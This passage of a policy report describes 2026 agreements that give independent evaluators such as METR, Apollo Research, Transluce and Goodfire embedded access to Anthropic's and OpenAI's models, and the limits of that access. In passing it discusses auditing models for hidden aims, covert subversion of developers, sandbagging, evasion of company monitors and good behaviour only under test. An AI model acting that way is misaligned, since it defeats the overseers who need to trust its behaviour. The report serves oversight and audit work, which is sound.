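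The companies and evaluators also published their own terms. OpenAI released its terms on 22 September. They consist of four areas for testing and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is common in computer security and makes sense when the assessor has found a way to defeat safeguards. It makes less sense for evidence that a model has hidden aims, because publishing that evidence doesn't give attackers a method and the company may not know how to fix the problem.

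Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. This answers part of Cotra's complaint that companies' claims are too vague to audit, because the company would first have to write down a claim that could turn out to be false.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to carry out its pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

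Two METR publications show how much the terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted their review or blocked its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

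The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on the new, deeper access, but readers saw much less of the evidence. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

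A company can give up its veto and still keep most of the evidence private. To guard against this, METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that part of the argument is missing, but they can't evaluate that part themselves.

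That assessment was about the pace of research, but the same terms would cause more trouble for white-box results. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as activations often do. If an auditor reported that a probe had found signs of deception, and the company redacted how the auditor built the probe, outsiders couldn't judge whether the finding was a false alarm.

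### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms, under which assessors can receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The table compares the four.

| Assessor | Subject | Extent | Publication | Work on internals |
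|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two public reports, with possible redactions | Not specified |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Continuing collaboration | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first | METR's policy is to disclose redactions that matter | Not specified |
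| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks | Public report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Not specified |

Only Goodfire's agreement is expressly about model internals. Its interpretability researchers, who study what a network's activations represent, will use their own software to analyse OpenAI's models. But this agreement least resembles an audit, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may find more than an audit would, but it gives the public little independent evidence about what is inside the models.

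Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't elicit such subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any attempt would be detectable in their reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records of flagged behaviour, along with tools and computing power for independent tests. If all six people work full-time, they will have about 3,800 hours, 16 times as many as the testers had in the UK AI Security Institute's audit for sandbagging.

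An auditor could learn more from comparing checkpoints than from steering a finished model. If covert behaviour becomes more common between two checkpoints, the auditor can look at what training rewarded in between. The auditor only needs to sample from each version and read the training records, so this is black-box elicitation with outside-the-box access.

METR's part also relies mainly on transcripts and sampling. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, using transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records and samples from relevant checkpoints. Within the chosen run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can run its own elicitation experiments. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another test of its monitors, citing a proposal METR published in October. Such a test would measure whether the company catches a misbehaving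 model, and evaluators can run it without reading the model's activations.

The Transluce pilot starts in early December. Transluce will have access to the raw reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can apply some of its own tools to the available models. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI approves which staff members take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI declined. The pilot's six weeks include about 30 working days, or fewer with the winter holidays, but still more than the 20 in the European guidance.

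Transluce keeps editorial control, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. The full report, including those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Critics immediately said that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read the internal messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

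Much of the argument concerns Apollo Research, which had published the limits on its own access. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees from raising concerns.

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo Research could report this only if the records showed it or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, it could only report that OpenAI had declined to confirm the information and explain how this limited its conclusions.

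OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that a process exists for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

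Apollo Research called for employee-equivalent access in September. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the November agreement more modestly, as a pilot with "scoped rules of access", and treats the right to explain the limits publicly as essential. Under the agreement, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

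The critics are right that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's, and assessors can speak only to approved staff, a restriction employees wouldn't normally face. OpenAI is also right that the four groups will see far more than outside testers usually have. Mowshowitz shares the critics' view of the pledge but accepts OpenAI's point, and he welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors.

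Neither side says much about activations. Internal messages and unplanned conversations would help an auditor find out whether staff had ignored a warning, which no white-box tool can show, but not whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. To check that, Apollo Research would need to steer the model or at least edit its reasoning, as it did with o3. The public terms don't settle whether it can do either.

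### Google and government institutes

Google's public position is closer to the older practice. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other firms. Early access gives testers more time, but it doesn't by itself let them see inside a model. Google has signed the European Code, so it has the same duties towards outside evaluators as OpenAI and Anthropic.

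Government institutes have mostly asked for versions with fewer safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the British and American institutes several configurations of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected, and live scores from the classifiers that block dangerous requests. This let the institutes distinguish requests the model refused from requests a filter blocked. They had this access by agreement, whereas the Commission can legally demand it.

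### Who can run which test

A company can run every test in the table below on its own models, and anyone with suitable computers can run most of them on an open model. The table therefore covers only closed models. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic could in principle allow it to run all the tests, if that access matches what Anthropic's own risk teams have.

| Test | Ordinary customers | Outside evaluators with an agreement |
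|---|---|---|
| Prompting the released model | Yes | Yes |
| Prefilling an answer | Rarely, and generally not on recent Claude models | If the company allows it |
| Reading output probabilities | On some models | If the company allows it; the European Code lists them |
| Reading raw reasoning | Usually not | METR at several companies; Transluce at OpenAI |
| Editing raw reasoning | No | Apollo Research, working with OpenAI on o3 |
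| Prompting a version with fewer safeguards | No | British and American government institutes at Anthropic |
| Sampling from unreleased versions | No | Apollo Research, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
| Fine-tuning | On some models, with filters on the training data | If the company allows it; not specified in OpenAI's November terms |
| Reading activations | No | Goodfire at OpenAI |
| Steering | No | Not specified in OpenAI's November terms |
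| Editing weights directly | No | Not specified in OpenAI's November terms |
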